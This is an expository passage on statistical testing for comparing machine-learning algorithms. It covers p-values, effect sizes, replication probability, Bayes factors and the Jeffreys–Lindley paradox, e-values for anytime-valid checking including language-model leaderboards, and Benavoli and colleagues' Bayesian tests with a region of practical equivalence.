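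Rejecting a hypothesis that was certain to be false can still show which algorithm is better. A two-sided test at the 0.05 threshold rejects in favour of the wrong algorithm at most 2.5% of the time, however small the true difference. This is useful when choosing between two algorithms that are equally fast and easy to maintain. It is less useful if the better algorithm is slower or harder to maintain, because the choice then depends on how much better it is.

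### The size of the difference

The effect size is how large a difference is, regardless of the number of observations. A p-value depends on the effect size, the amount of data and the noise.

A statistically significant difference can be very small. Benavoli and colleagues compared nbc with aode on the "hepatitis" data set using the correlated t-test. With only 15 of the 100 cross-validation results, the p-value was 0.077. With all 100, it was 0.048, so the test rejected the null hypothesis, although every difference in their plot lies within one percentage point of zero.

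The example is weaker than it looks because the other 85 results come from the same patients, so they are not new data in the sense that the false-null argument requires. The t-statistic rose only from about 1.9 to 2.0. The correction for overlapping training sets puts a lower limit on the standard error, so even endless repetition with the same mean and spread would bring the p-value down only to about 0.037. The plot is also puzzling because its differences all lie within one point. The data set has only 155 patients, so a test fold holds 15 or 16, and one extra error changes the accuracy on that fold by more than six points. The plotted differences can therefore hardly be the raw results for each fold.

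Two other data sets show that small p-values can accompany very different ranges of differences in accuracy. The p-value is 0.001 on "ecoli", which concerns the location of proteins in a bacterium, and below 0.0005 on "iris", which concerns species of flower. The differences range from 10 points in nbc's favour to 25 points in aode's on ecoli, but only from zero to 7 points in aode's favour on iris. Benavoli and colleagues later describe iris as the more uncertain of the two, but this seems to be a slip, because their plots and their overview of all 54 data sets show a wider spread on ecoli.

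The p-values are similar because the t-statistic is a ratio. With 100 cross-validation results, a p-value of 0.001 means that the mean difference is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences. The differences are spread about five times as widely on ecoli as on iris, so the mean difference must also be several times as large. Someone who saw only the two p-values would think that aode's advantage was about the same size on both data sets.

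### What the signed-rank test detects

It is unclear which difference the signed-rank test's p-value refers to. If the differences are not symmetrically distributed, it is not the median difference.

The rank sum of the wins equals the number of pairs of differences whose average is positive, including pairs of a difference with itself. For example, the differences −2, −1, 4 and 5 form ten pairs, seven of which have a positive average, and the rank sum of the wins is also 7. So the test detects whether the average of two randomly chosen differences is more likely to be positive or negative. The answer can disagree with both the median and the mean, as two invented comparisons over 100 data sets show.

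| A's wins | A's losses | Median difference | Mean difference | Signed-rank test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, by about 1 point | 40, by about 3 points | +1 | −0.6 | rejects in favour of B, p = 0.017 |
| 80, by about 1 point | 20, by about 10 points | +1 | −1.2 | rejects in favour of A, p = 0.014 |

In the first comparison, the test rejects the null hypothesis in favour of B although A wins on most data sets. In the second, it rejects in favour of A although A's average accuracy is worse. Neither result is an error, because the test takes into account both how often an algorithm wins and how the sizes of its wins rank. But a researcher who reports either result as "significantly better" should say in what sense. Neither result shows that the winner's whole distribution of scores is better, which requires a different kind of comparison.

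For nbc and aode the distinction makes no difference, because aode won far more often and also had the largest win.

### Practical importance

A significant result does not show whether a difference is large enough to matter, which depends on what the algorithm is for. Benavoli and colleagues treated differences of up to one percentage point as negligible and used a Bayesian analysis to calculate the probability that each difference was negligible or larger. They made 540 comparisons, each of two classifiers on one data set, and 199 were significant. In 142 of these (71%), the probability that the difference was larger than one point, in the same direction, was above 95%. In 51 (26%) the analysis was undecided, and in 6 (3%) the probability that the difference was negligible was above 95%.

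So on data sets like these, significance was a fairly good guide to importance. Of the 19 significant differences between nbc and aode, only the one on hepatitis was negligible. Significant differences are more often negligible when the algorithms are nearly the same. The decision tree j48 and its slightly modified version differed significantly on four data sets, and on two of those the difference was negligible. Significant differences would also be negligible more often with more data, as in the McNemar example.

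A significant result can come from a very small effect. *Is p-value < 0.05 enough?* (Neumann, Plastino and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of aspirin for preventing heart attacks that followed more than 22,000 participants for about five years. The p-value was below 0.00001, the researchers stopped the trial early, and doctors recommended aspirin for prevention. The effect later turned out to be extremely small, so many people had risked side effects for no benefit.

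Even a large, real difference may be unrelated to the idea a paper proposes. Drummond points out that researchers typically tune their own algorithm carefully and run the established one with its default settings. A significance test can reject the hypothesis that the two perform equally, but it cannot separate the effect of the new idea from that of the tuning.

### Would a repeat agree?

Berrar (2024), in *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, estimates that when a typical comparison over 44 data sets gives a p-value of 0.01, a repeat has about a 75% chance of also being significant. Many researchers believe the chance is 99%. In a survey published in 1986, 60% of 70 academic psychologists made this mistake.

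Berrar defines a repeat as an experiment with the same algorithms, sample sizes and test, on new data drawn from the same populations. It succeeds if its result is significant in the same direction as the first. The chance of success is almost exactly the test's power, which doesn't depend on how the first experiment turned out. The first p-value matters only because it helps to estimate that power.

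Suppose A beats B on 29 of 44 data sets. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.049, and the best estimate of A's probability of winning on a new data set is 29/44, or 66%. A repeat on 44 new data sets is significant if A wins at least 29 of them. If the 66% estimate is right, the chance of that is 57%. It is close to a half because the first result was only just significant. The 95% confidence interval for A's probability of winning runs from 50.1% to 79.5%, so the chance of a significant repeat could be anywhere from 2.5% to 99%.

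To check such estimates, Berrar ran four studies on artificial data, which made it possible to repeat each experiment 1,000 times on fresh samples. Two studies compared naive Bayes with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap, over 20 and 44 data sets respectively. The other two used ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 examples and a corrected t-test. One compared a support vector machine with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, while varying the number of features. The other compared a support vector machine with a copy of itself in which Berrar had replaced some answers with the correct ones to control the size of the copy's advantage.

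| Comparison | p-value of the average experiment | Repeats significant in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine and random forest, 11 features | 0.050 | 45% |
| Support vector machine and copy, 3% of answers replaced | 0.034 | 50% |
| Support vector machine and copy, 4% replaced | 0.0205 | 70% |
| Support vector machine and copy, 7% replaced | 0.0043 | 97% |
| Naive Bayes and support vector machine, 20 data sets (signed-rank test) | 0.0027 | 96% |
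| Support vector machine and random forest, 24 features | 0.0025 | 96% |
| Naive Bayes and support vector machine, 44 data sets (signed-rank test) | 0.0016 | 94% |

In the four studies, about 95% of repeats succeeded when the p-value was between 0.0016 and 0.0043. Berrar therefore recommends that authors who report new discoveries aim for a p-value of around 0.003.

The finding about p-values near 0.05 is solid, since it follows from the definition of power as well as from the simulations. The threshold of 0.003 is less general. If a test statistic is normally distributed with the same spread whether or not the null hypothesis is true, a p-value of 0.003 corresponds to a success rate of only about 84%, and 95% requires a p-value of about 0.0003. Berrar's signed-rank statistic varied less between repeats than this calculation assumes, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.78 instead of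 1 in one group of experiments.

The p-values in the table are also for average experiments, but a researcher has only one experiment, which may have been lucky. In one group of 1,000 experiments over 20 data sets, naive Bayes won on 15 data sets on average, and 537 experiments were significant by the sign test. In 90 of the experiments it won on 18 data sets, which gives a p-value of 0.0004. A researcher who ran one of those 90 would have been very confident that a repeat would also be significant, but the chance of that was only 54%. Berrar acknowledges this, and adds that real repeats differ in more ways, since another researcher may choose other data sets or write the code differently.

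Significant results are even less likely to replicate when few of the tested differences are real. In the example with 100 real differences and 80% power, 80 of the 125 significant results reflect real differences and 45 are false positives. If every experiment were repeated exactly, about 64 of the 80 and about one of the 45 would be significant again in the same direction, which is only 52% of the 125.

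### An effect size beside the p-value

All of these are arguably readers' mistakes, since a p-value is a correct answer to a narrow question and researchers can answer the others by reporting more. In 2021 a task force of the American Statistical Association defended the tests, affirming that they make conclusions more rigorous when researchers apply and interpret them properly. Neumann and colleagues also want to keep the tests, but with the effect size and power reported alongside them. Drummond would replace the tests with confidence intervals so that readers can judge the size of a gain.

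Neumann and colleagues surveyed all 69 articles that the journal *Machine Learning* published in 2017. Nine of them compared classifiers with a significance test, and none of the nine reported an effect size or the test's power. Four of the nine reported only whether their p-values were below the threshold.

The choice of effect size also matters. For the signed-rank test, Neumann and colleagues use r, the standardised statistic divided by the square root of twice the number of pairs. For nbc and aode this is 4.8/√108, or 0.46, a medium effect on the usual scale. But r has the same weakness as the test, because it depends only on ranks. An algorithm that won by 0.01 points on each of the 54 data sets would have the same r, about 0.62 (a large effect), as one that won by 10 points on each. To avoid this, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends giving the difference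 in its natural units first and using standardised measures only as a supplement.

When researchers report only significant differences, the reported differences tend to be too large. With 20 runs of each optimiser and a true difference of 0.2σ, the observed difference must exceed 0.62σ to be significant. Every significant result therefore overstates the size of the true difference at least threefold, and about one in twenty favours the wrong optimiser. Confidence intervals don't solve this, because the 95% interval contains the true difference in only about 70% of these significant results. With 390 runs of each optimiser, which gives 80% power, significant results overstate the difference by only about 13% on average.

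*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) lists this exaggeration among the known problems of evaluating with small samples. Patra and Jha report an analysis of 23,551 randomised medical trials. Among those with a p-value from 0.001 to 0.05, about one in ten of the 95% intervals missed the true effect, twice the expected rate. They also cite a comparison of psychology articles that shows how strong the selection can be. The first hypothesis was confirmed in 96% of ordinary articles, but in only 44% of those that journals had accepted before the results were known.

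Reporting an effect size beside a p-value does no harm if the researcher does so for every comparison, significant or not. If the researcher reports only the significant comparisons, the reported effect sizes will be too large on average, especially in experiments with the fewest runs.

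## How could the strength of evidence be measured?

A p-value is calculated under the null hypothesis alone. A small one means that the data would be unusual if the two algorithms performed equally. But the data might be just as unusual if the algorithms differed, in which case the data would be no evidence of a difference.

*Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (Sellke, Bayarri and Berger, 2001) shows that a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 can be evidence for the null hypothesis, even though the test rejects it. If the null hypothesis is true, 1% of tests give a p-value in that range. If the true difference is two standard errors, 3.7% do. If it is four standard errors, only about 0.5% do, because most p-values are then far smaller. So in an experiment large enough for any real difference to be about four standard errors, a p-value of 0.045 is evidence for equality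 by about 2 to 1.

### Bayes' rule and the Bayes factor

Evidence therefore has to compare two hypotheses. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after seeing data, makes the comparison explicit when we write it in terms of odds. Let H₀ be the hypothesis that the algorithms perform equally and H₁ the hypothesis that they differ:

P(H₁ | data) / P(H₀ | data) = [P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₀)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₀)]

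The left side is the posterior odds. The first bracket on the right contains everything the data contribute, and it is a likelihood ratio if each hypothesis fixes the probability of every possible result. The last bracket is the prior odds, which express how plausible a difference was before the experiment.

The base-rate table for significant results was a calculation of this kind. With 100 real differences in 1,000 comparisons, the prior odds of a real difference are 1 to 9. With 80% power and a significance threshold of 0.05, a significant result is 0.80/0.05 = 16 times as likely when there is a real difference as when there is none. The posterior odds are therefore 16 to 9, which matches the 80 true positives and 45 false positives in the table.

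The hypothesis that two algorithms differ (H₁) does not fix the probability of a result, because they could differ by a little or a lot. To calculate P(data | H₁), a researcher has to assign a prior distribution to the possible differences and average the probability of the data over it. The Bayes factor is the ratio between this probability and the probability of the data if the algorithms are equal. A Bayes factor of 5 means the data are five times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. A Bayes factor can also provide evidence that the algorithms are equal, which a p-value cannot.

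### The same p-value from 100 items and from 10,000

Suppose A and B answer the same benchmark questions, and the sign test compares them on the questions that exactly one of them gets right. A gets 61 of 100 such questions right in a small experiment and 5,105 of 10,000 in a large one. The two-sided p-values are almost the same, 0.035 and 0.037.

If the algorithms are equal, A wins each decided item with probability ½, and the probability of exactly 61 wins is C(100, 61)/2¹⁰⁰, or 0.0071. One choice for the alternative is a uniform prior, which treats every win rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Under that prior, all 101 possible win counts, from 0 to 100, are equally probable, so 61 wins has probability 1/101, or 0.0099. The Bayes factor is 0.0099/0.0071, or about 1.4 to 1 in favor of a difference.

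In the large experiment, the probability of exactly 5,105 wins is 0.00088 if the algorithms are equal and 1/10,001, or 0.00010, under the uniform prior. The Bayes factor is therefore about 8.8 to 1 in favor of equality. Someone who started with even odds would put the probability of a difference at 58% after the small experiment and 10% after the large one.

This conflict is called the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, after Harold Jeffreys, who described it in 1939, and Dennis Lindley, who drew attention to it in 1957. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) gives a more extreme case. With a normal prior, even prior odds and 16,818 observations, a result that is only just significant at the 0.05 threshold leaves a 95% probability that the null hypothesis is true.

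To see the cause, compare equality with the single win rate that fits the data best. A win rate of 0.61 makes the small experiment's result 11.5 times as probable as equality does, and a win rate of 0.5105 makes the large experiment's result 9.1 times as probable. These likelihood ratios are similar, like the p-values. But the uniform prior spreads its weight over all win rates, and only those within a few standard errors of the observed one fit the data. For a prior that is flat over a range much wider than the standard error,

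Bayes factor for a difference ≈ best likelihood ratio × 2.5 × standard error / width of the prior

where 2.5 is √(2π). The standard error of the win rate is about 0.049 in the small experiment and 0.005 in the large one. The formula gives 11.5 × 2.5 × 0.049 = 1.4 and 9.1 × 2.5 × 0.005 = 0.11, which is 8.8 to 1 for equality. Physicists call the ratio of the standard error to the width of the prior the Ockham factor, according to *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013), because it penalises a hypothesis that could have accommodated almost any result.

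Robert points out that the p-value would not stay at 0.035 as the experiment grew. If A's true win rate were 0.61, 10,000 decided items would give about 6,100 wins, and both the p-value and the Bayes factor would overwhelmingly support a difference. The paradox therefore doesn't mean that the two measures disagree more and more as one experiment grows.

### How far the answer depends on the prior

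A uniform prior is a strange description of two similar algorithms, because it gives a probability of one half to one of them winning more than three quarters of the decided items. The table shows the Bayes factor when the prior is uniform over narrower ranges.

| Win rates the prior allows | 61 of 100 | 5,105 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 for a difference | 8.8 to 1 for equality |
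| 0.45 to 0.55 | 1.6 to 1 for a difference | 1.1 to 1 for a difference |
| 0.48 to 0.52 | 1.1 to 1 for a difference | 2.8 to 1 for a difference |

The small experiment gives weak evidence under all three priors, but the conclusion from the large experiment reverses with the choice of prior. The large experiment's ratio of 8.8 to 1 in favor of equality is therefore more evidence against large differences than evidence for exact equality, and readers learn very little from that ratio without knowing the prior.

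Several methods reduce this dependence. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) constructs priors that are indifferent to the sample size, which makes the paradox vanish. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) notes that replacing exact equality with a small interval also avoids it. An interval is closer to what researchers mean when they call two algorithms equal. Exact equality is a good approximation to an interval only if the interval extends less than a quarter of a standard error on each side, a condition that Sellke and colleagues take from *Testing Precise Hypotheses* (Berger and Delampady, 1987). In the example, that is 1.25 percentage points of win rate with 100 items but only 0.125 with 10,000, so a test of exact equality approximates a test of near-equality less well as the experiment grows. Bayesian tests that estimate the size of the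 difference avoid giving any special weight to exact equality.

### The most a p-value can show

Sellke and colleagues found a limit on the Bayes factor that doesn't require choosing a particular prior. If p is below 1/e, or about 0.37, the Bayes factor against the null hypothesis is at most

1 / (−e × p × ln p)

The derivation treats the p-value as the data. If the null hypothesis is true, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. If the null hypothesis is false, small values should be more likely, which can be modeled with the simple family of densities ξp^(ξ−1), where ξ is between 0 and 1. The likelihood ratio against the null hypothesis is then ξp^(ξ−1), which is largest when ξ = −1/ln p. Substituting that value gives the formula. No prior over ξ can give a larger ratio, because it would only average the likelihood ratio over different values of ξ.

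| p-value | Largest Bayes factor against the null hypothesis | Smallest probability of the null hypothesis, from even prior odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 39% |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.005 | 13.9 | 6.7% |
| 0.001 | 53 | 1.8% |

The limit is about 3 to 1 for both experiments in the example. The narrowest prior in the table above comes close to this limit in the large experiment.

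The bound assumes a precise null hypothesis, such as exact equality, not a claim like "A is no better than B". It also assumes that the p-value is uniformly distributed when the null hypothesis is true, which is only roughly so for rank tests with a handful of runs, and that p-values under the alternative concentrate near zero in a particular way. Sellke and colleagues prove the bound for a much wider class of densities than the simple family. For normal data and a symmetric prior with a single peak at zero, they find an exact limit of 2.4 to 1 at p = 0.05, almost the same as the formula's. The bound fails for a symmetric prior that puts all its weight on two points chosen to fit the data, where the evidence against the null hypothesis can reach 3.4 to 1.

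The bound is useful for reading published results because it needs only the p-value. But it is a maximum, so the actual Bayes factor can be much smaller or even support equality, as with the 5,105 wins. Sellke and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is biased against the null hypothesis. Whenever the researcher can specify the alternative, they recommend a full Bayes factor or a significance test whose error rate depends on the observed data.

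### E-values

An e-value measures the evidence against a null hypothesis while keeping a significance test's guarantee on false positives. It is the observed value of a quantity E, calculated from the data, that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) explains it as a bet. A ticket costs one dollar and pays E dollars once the data are in. If the null hypothesis is true, buyers don't make money on average, so a ticket that pays 20 dollars is evidence that the null hypothesis is false.

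Rejecting the null hypothesis when E is at least 1/α gives a false positive rate of at most α. The proof takes two lines:

1. Let q be the probability that E ≥ 1/α if the null hypothesis is true. Since E is never negative, its expected value is at least q × 1/α.
2. Its expected value is also at most 1, so q/α ≤ 1, and therefore q ≤ α.

For α = 0.05, the test rejects when the e-value reaches 20.

The Bayes factor in the example is an e-value for exact equality. For each possible count of wins k, it is 1/101, the probability of k under the uniform prior, divided by P₀(k), the probability of k if the algorithms are equal. Its expected value under equality is the sum of P₀(k) × (1/101)/P₀(k) over all 101 counts, and P₀(k) cancels to leave 101 × 1/101 = 1. The same cancellation works for any prior fixed before the data are seen, so a badly chosen prior can make a real difference harder to detect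 but cannot raise the rate of false positives.

The e-values in the example are 1.4 and 0.11, both far below 20. With 100 decided items and this prior, A would need 66 wins for the e-value to reach 20, while the sign test rejects at 61 wins.

The cancellation relies on the null hypothesis being a single distribution. "Equal average accuracy" is compatible with many distributions of scores, and an e-value must have an expected value of at most 1 under each of them. Most Bayes factors fail this condition. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) note in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that a Bayes factor is guaranteed to be an e-value only for the average of those distributions, weighted by the prior. Grünwald and colleagues prove that suitable e-values still exist for very general null hypotheses, and that the best ones are again Bayes factors, though sometimes with unusual priors.

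### Checking results while runs accumulate

Researchers often look at the first few runs before deciding whether to do more, but an ordinary p-value's guarantee against false positives assumes a sample size fixed in advance. In a simulation by Patra and Jha, checking the p-value up to 100 times as the data came in, and stopping as soon as it fell below 0.05, gave a false positive in 37.6% of experiments.

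E-values allow this kind of checking. After A has won a of the first n decided items, the uniform prior predicts that A will win the next one with probability (a + 1)/(n + 2). The e-value starts at 1 and, after each decided item, is multiplied by twice the probability that the prediction gave to the actual winner. If A wins the first item, for example, the prediction for A on the second is 2/3, so the e-value is multiplied by 4/3 if A wins again and by 2/3 if B wins. If the algorithms are equal, these outcomes are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1. This holds at every step, so the expected e-value stays at 1. After 100 decided items with 61 wins for A, the e-value is 1.4 whatever the order of the wins, the same as the Bayes factor calculated from all 100 items at once.

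No rule for when to leave a fair game makes it profitable on average. So the value when a researcher stops is still an e-value, even if the rule is "stop as soon as it reaches 20". The two-line proof therefore still applies, and if the algorithms are equal, the probability that the value ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This result is called Ville's inequality. A running value that is an e-value under every stopping rule is called an e-process.

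Pairs of training runs can replace the items. If A beats B on every seed, the value after n pairs is 2ⁿ/(n + 1), which is 5.3 after five pairs and 28 after eight. Eight straight wins are therefore enough to reject at 0.05. The signed-rank test needs only six, but here the researcher can check the result after every pair instead of fixing the number of pairs beforehand.

Grünwald and colleagues show that a researcher can also multiply the e-values of successive experiments, even if the first result was the reason for running the second. Nugent and Deng, who reran a comparison because its first result was not significant, could have multiplied the e-values of the two runs and kept the guarantee on false positives.

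### E-values in comparisons of models

Most work that uses e-values to compare models is very recent and concerns language models, where each evaluation can be expensive. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. For each pair of models, the method runs two e-processes, one measuring the evidence for each model, and stops when either reaches 1/α. It also chooses prompts on which people are likely to have a clear preference, and reweights the results to correct for this choice. It ranked the models accurately with about 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget.

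The number of judgments saved depends on how different the models are. If a researcher draws prompts at random and bets optimally, the number of judgments needed for α = 0.05 is roughly 3 divided by the average growth in the log e-value per judgment. That is about 36 judgments if people prefer the better model 70% of the time, 600 at 55%, and 15,000 at 51%. The procedure assumes that one model is better, so for two equally good models it would usually continue until the budget ran out.

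Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, address rankings on a fixed benchmark, where scores change from run to run because the models' answers are partly random. They ran ten models 20 times on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In nine of the 20 runs, the ranking differed from the one based on the average of all 20, always among three closely matched models. Their method updates an e-process for each ordered pair of models after every run and limits the probability of ever making even one false claim across all pairs. After two runs it had settled 41 of the 45 pairs and left the others marked as unresolved. It can also test whether one model is better by more than a chosen margin.

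Gao and colleagues found that simpler e-processes, which treat benchmark questions as independent draws from one population, can lead to too many false claims. Two models may have almost the same average on GSM8K even though each is much better on some questions. Gao and colleagues' own method still requires independent runs, and they warn that different random seeds don't ensure this if, for example, the runs share a cache of earlier answers.

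Other work applies the same tools to related problems. *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (2026) covers finding the best few models in a group. In *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) use p-values and e-values to choose settings for an already trained model.

E-values are not yet part of ordinary practice. Gao and colleagues report that leaderboards commonly give each model a single average score, without indicating which differences the data support. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, write that many potential users don't know what e-values are. Patra and Jha describe industrial use of related methods, but for online experiments, such as comparing two versions of a website.

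### The cost in power

A test based on an e-value requires a larger observed difference to reject than one based on a p-value. For normally distributed data and the 0.05 threshold, an ordinary test rejects when the observed difference is 1.96 standard errors from zero. Grünwald and colleagues show that even an e-value tuned to the sample size requires about 2.72. Reaching 80% power then takes about 60% more runs. For a true difference of 0.2σ, that is around 630 runs of each optimiser instead of 390. A Bayes factor with a fixed, wide prior requires even more standard errors, and the number grows with the sample size.

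In the example with 100 decided items, if A's true win rate is 65%, the sign test rejects equality about 83% of the time and the e-value reaches 20 about 46% of the time. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) reports a similar gap in its own example, where an ordinary test has 90% power and an e-process has 44%. E-processes often need nearly twice the data to match the ordinary test's power, according to the paper. It proposes allowing repeated checking by predicting whether the ordinary test would reject at the planned sample size. This method needed only about 2% more data.

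These comparisons fix the sample size, which is the case least favourable to e-values. A researcher using an e-process can stop early when the difference turns out to be large. In preliminary experiments by Grünwald and colleagues, such a test for normal data needed about as much data on average as an ordinary t-test, because it often stopped early. The loss of power mainly affects people who can't stop early, such as someone reanalysing a published table with five runs of each algorithm.

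### What counts as evidence?

Statisticians don't agree on what a measure of evidence should do. Robert describes one side of the dispute, which goes back to Jeffreys. A p-value includes the probability of results more extreme than the observed one, so it can reject a hypothesis for failing to predict results that never occurred. On this view, evidence should depend only on the observed data, as likelihood ratios and Bayes factors do. The logarithm of a likelihood ratio also adds up over independent observations, and Polson and colleagues cite a proof by I. J. Good that no other measure has both properties.

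Robert discusses an objection from the econometrician Aris Spanos, who argues that a Bayes factor can lead people to accept a null hypothesis wrongly. The large experiment shows why the objection is a serious one. A win rate of 0.5105 fits the data nine times better than equality does, yet the Bayes factor with a uniform prior favors equality by 8.8 to 1. Both figures are correct because they compare equality with different alternatives. The hypothesis that the algorithms differ is definite only once someone specifies how much they might differ, and Spanos and Robert disagree about whether evidence should depend on that choice.

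E-values depend on a similar choice, because two researchers who bet differently will get different e-values from the same data. The false positive guarantee holds for both bets, but it doesn't establish how strong the evidence is when the e-value is 5. Small e-values are even harder to interpret. An e-value of 0.11 may mean that the algorithms are equal or that the researcher bet poorly. A researcher who bet heavily on B when A was better would also get a value near zero. Patra and Jha add that 20 is a threshold for rejecting with a known error rate and should not be read as equivalent to p = 0.05 on a scale of evidence.

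## What do Bayesian tests report instead?

Bayes factors and e-values usually measure the evidence against the hypothesis that two algorithms perform exactly equally. Benavoli and colleagues consider that hypothesis false before the experiment starts, so they propose estimating the size of the difference instead. Bayes' rule combines a prior distribution over the possible differences with the data to produce a posterior distribution, which researchers can use to calculate the probability that the true difference lies in any range they choose.

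The most important range is the region of practical equivalence, which contains the differences too small to matter. For classification accuracy, Benavoli and colleagues set it at plus or minus one percentage point. The region divides the posterior distribution into three parts, whose areas are the probabilities that A is practically better (by more than one point), that B is practically better, and that the two are practically equivalent. Benavoli and colleagues describe one test for a single data set and two for multiple data sets.

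### The test for a single data set

The Bayesian correlated t-test uses the same cross-validation differences as the ordinary one. It models each difference as the true mean difference μ plus normally distributed noise, with correlation ρ between any two noise terms. It sets ρ by the same rule of thumb as the ordinary test. The prior is flat, so it treats all values of μ as equally plausible. The posterior distribution of μ is then a Student distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, centred on the observed mean x̄, and its scale is the standard error from the ordinary test.

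On the "anneal" data set, nbc was 1.94 points less accurate than aode on average, and the scale is 0.55 points. About 95.4% of the posterior distribution lies below −1 point, 4.6% lies between −1 and +1, and almost nothing lies above +1. So the probability that aode is practically better on this data set is about 95%.

The test also gives different results for audiology and breast-cancer, the two data sets whose p-values were almost the same. The published means and p-values imply a 91% probability of practical equivalence on audiology and 68% on breast-cancer, where the results were noisier.

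Benavoli and colleagues reach a verdict when one of the three probabilities exceeds 95%. This threshold follows from treating a wrong verdict as 20 times as bad as no verdict, which makes a verdict worthwhile only when its probability of being wrong is below 1/20. If a wrong verdict were only five times as bad, the threshold would be 80%.

### Results on 540 comparisons

Benavoli and colleagues applied this rule to the same 540 comparisons they had made with the significance test, each between two classifiers on one data set.

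| Significance test | Bayesian: equivalent | Bayesian: practically different | Bayesian: undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not reject | 74 | 0 | 267 | 341 |
| Rejects | 6 | 142 | 51 | 199 |
| Total | 80 | 142 | 318 | 540 |

The Bayesian test was conclusive in 222 comparisons and the significance test in 199. The Bayesian test classified the algorithms as equivalent in 22% of the 341 comparisons where the significance test was inconclusive.

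The total number of verdicts depends heavily on one pair of classifiers. Of the 74 new verdicts of equivalence, 40 came from comparing j48, a decision tree, with j48gr, a slightly modified version of it. Without that pair, the Bayesian test leaves 307 of the remaining 486 comparisons undecided, and the significance test leaves 291. So for classifiers that work differently, the Bayesian test was slightly less decisive on these data, although its verdicts are more informative.

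The Bayesian test is often undecided because it needs precise data to conclude that two algorithms are equivalent. Even if the observed difference is exactly zero, 95% of the posterior distribution fits inside the equivalence region only when the standard error is below about half a point. With ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, this requires the differences between folds to have a standard deviation below about 1.45 points. Many small data sets are too noisy for this, because one extra error on a test fold of 50 examples changes the accuracy by two points. More repetitions would hardly help, because the correction for overlapping training sets keeps the standard error from shrinking much.

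### How much of the gain is Bayesian?

On anneal, the posterior probability that nbc is the better classifier is 0.00033, half the two-sided p-value of 0.00065. With the flat prior, the posterior has the same shape and scale as the distribution the significance test uses, so the probability of the less likely direction is always half the two-sided p-value, and the 95% posterior interval is the same as the 95% confidence interval. Benavoli and colleagues call this flat prior the matching prior. They argue that the two approaches lead to very different inferences even when the numbers are equal.

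The numerical gain must therefore come from the region of practical equivalence. Without it, the 95% rule would be more lenient than the usual significance test, because a 95% probability for one direction corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.10. On the "grub-damage" data set, the p-value is 0.090, so the significance test does not reject. The posterior probability that nbc is better is 95.5%, which would be enough for a verdict without the region. With the region, the Bayesian test reaches no verdict, because the probability that nbc is better by more than one point is only about 90%. Equivalence tests are significance tests that can use a similar region and control the error rate.

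Benavoli and colleagues also rely on the region of practical equivalence, rather than a corrected threshold, to limit false alarms when a researcher makes many comparisons. This works only if the region is wide compared with the standard error. Suppose two algorithms perform exactly equally and the scores are normally distributed. If the standard error is 1 point, the 95% rule produces a false finding of a practical difference about 0.8% of the time. If it is 5 points, the rate is about 6.5%, and it approaches 10% as the standard error grows.

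They also claim as an advantage that the posterior does not depend on the researcher's plan for collecting data. This is true, but the rate of false positives does depend on that plan. With independent scores and the matching prior, stopping when the posterior probability of either direction reaches 97.5% is the same as stopping when p falls below 0.05. Patra and Jha's simulation showed how many false positives that rule produces.

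Bayesian tests are also easier to interpret, because they report the probability that researchers want. But whether that probability is credible depends on the prior. A flat prior treats a difference of 40 points as just as plausible as a difference of half a point, and gives almost no weight to the region of practical equivalence. Suppose A beats B by 2 points with a standard error of 1 point. With a flat prior, the probability that A is practically better, meaning better by more than 1 point, is 84%. If the researcher knows from experience that the true differences between such variants are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, and uses that knowledge as the prior, the posterior centre moves from 2 points to 1 and the probability falls to 50%. Someone who tests dozens of small changes to a training recipe is in this second situation, and a flat prior will make too many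 of the changes look useful.

### The Bayesian signed-rank test

For a comparison across many data sets, Benavoli and colleagues offer a Bayesian counterpart of the signed-rank test. It starts from the mean difference on each data set and uses a Dirichlet process as its prior, which is a probability distribution over whole distributions. After the data are in, the unknown distribution of differences consists of the observed differences, each with a random weight. The prior adds one invented observation of zero, which has half the strength of a real data set. The calculation repeats three steps:

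1. Draw a random set of weights that add up to 1. They follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 1 for each data set and 0.5 for the invented observation.
2. Take every pair of differences, including each difference with itself, and see whether their average is below the region, inside it or above it. Add the product of the two weights to the total for that part.
3. Record which of the three totals is largest.

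Each verdict's reported probability is the share of draws in which that verdict had the largest total. Benavoli and colleagues used 150,000 draws, which took less than a second.

This example uses the differences −2, −1, 4 and 5 and a region of plus or minus 1, and omits the invented observation to keep the arithmetic short. If each difference has a weight of ¼, the totals are 3/16 below the region, 3/16 inside it and 10/16 above it. If a draw gives weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the totals become 0.55, 0.19 and 0.26, so the total below the region is now the largest. The test works with the observed distribution, whatever its shape, so it does not need the symmetry that the ordinary signed-rank test assumes.

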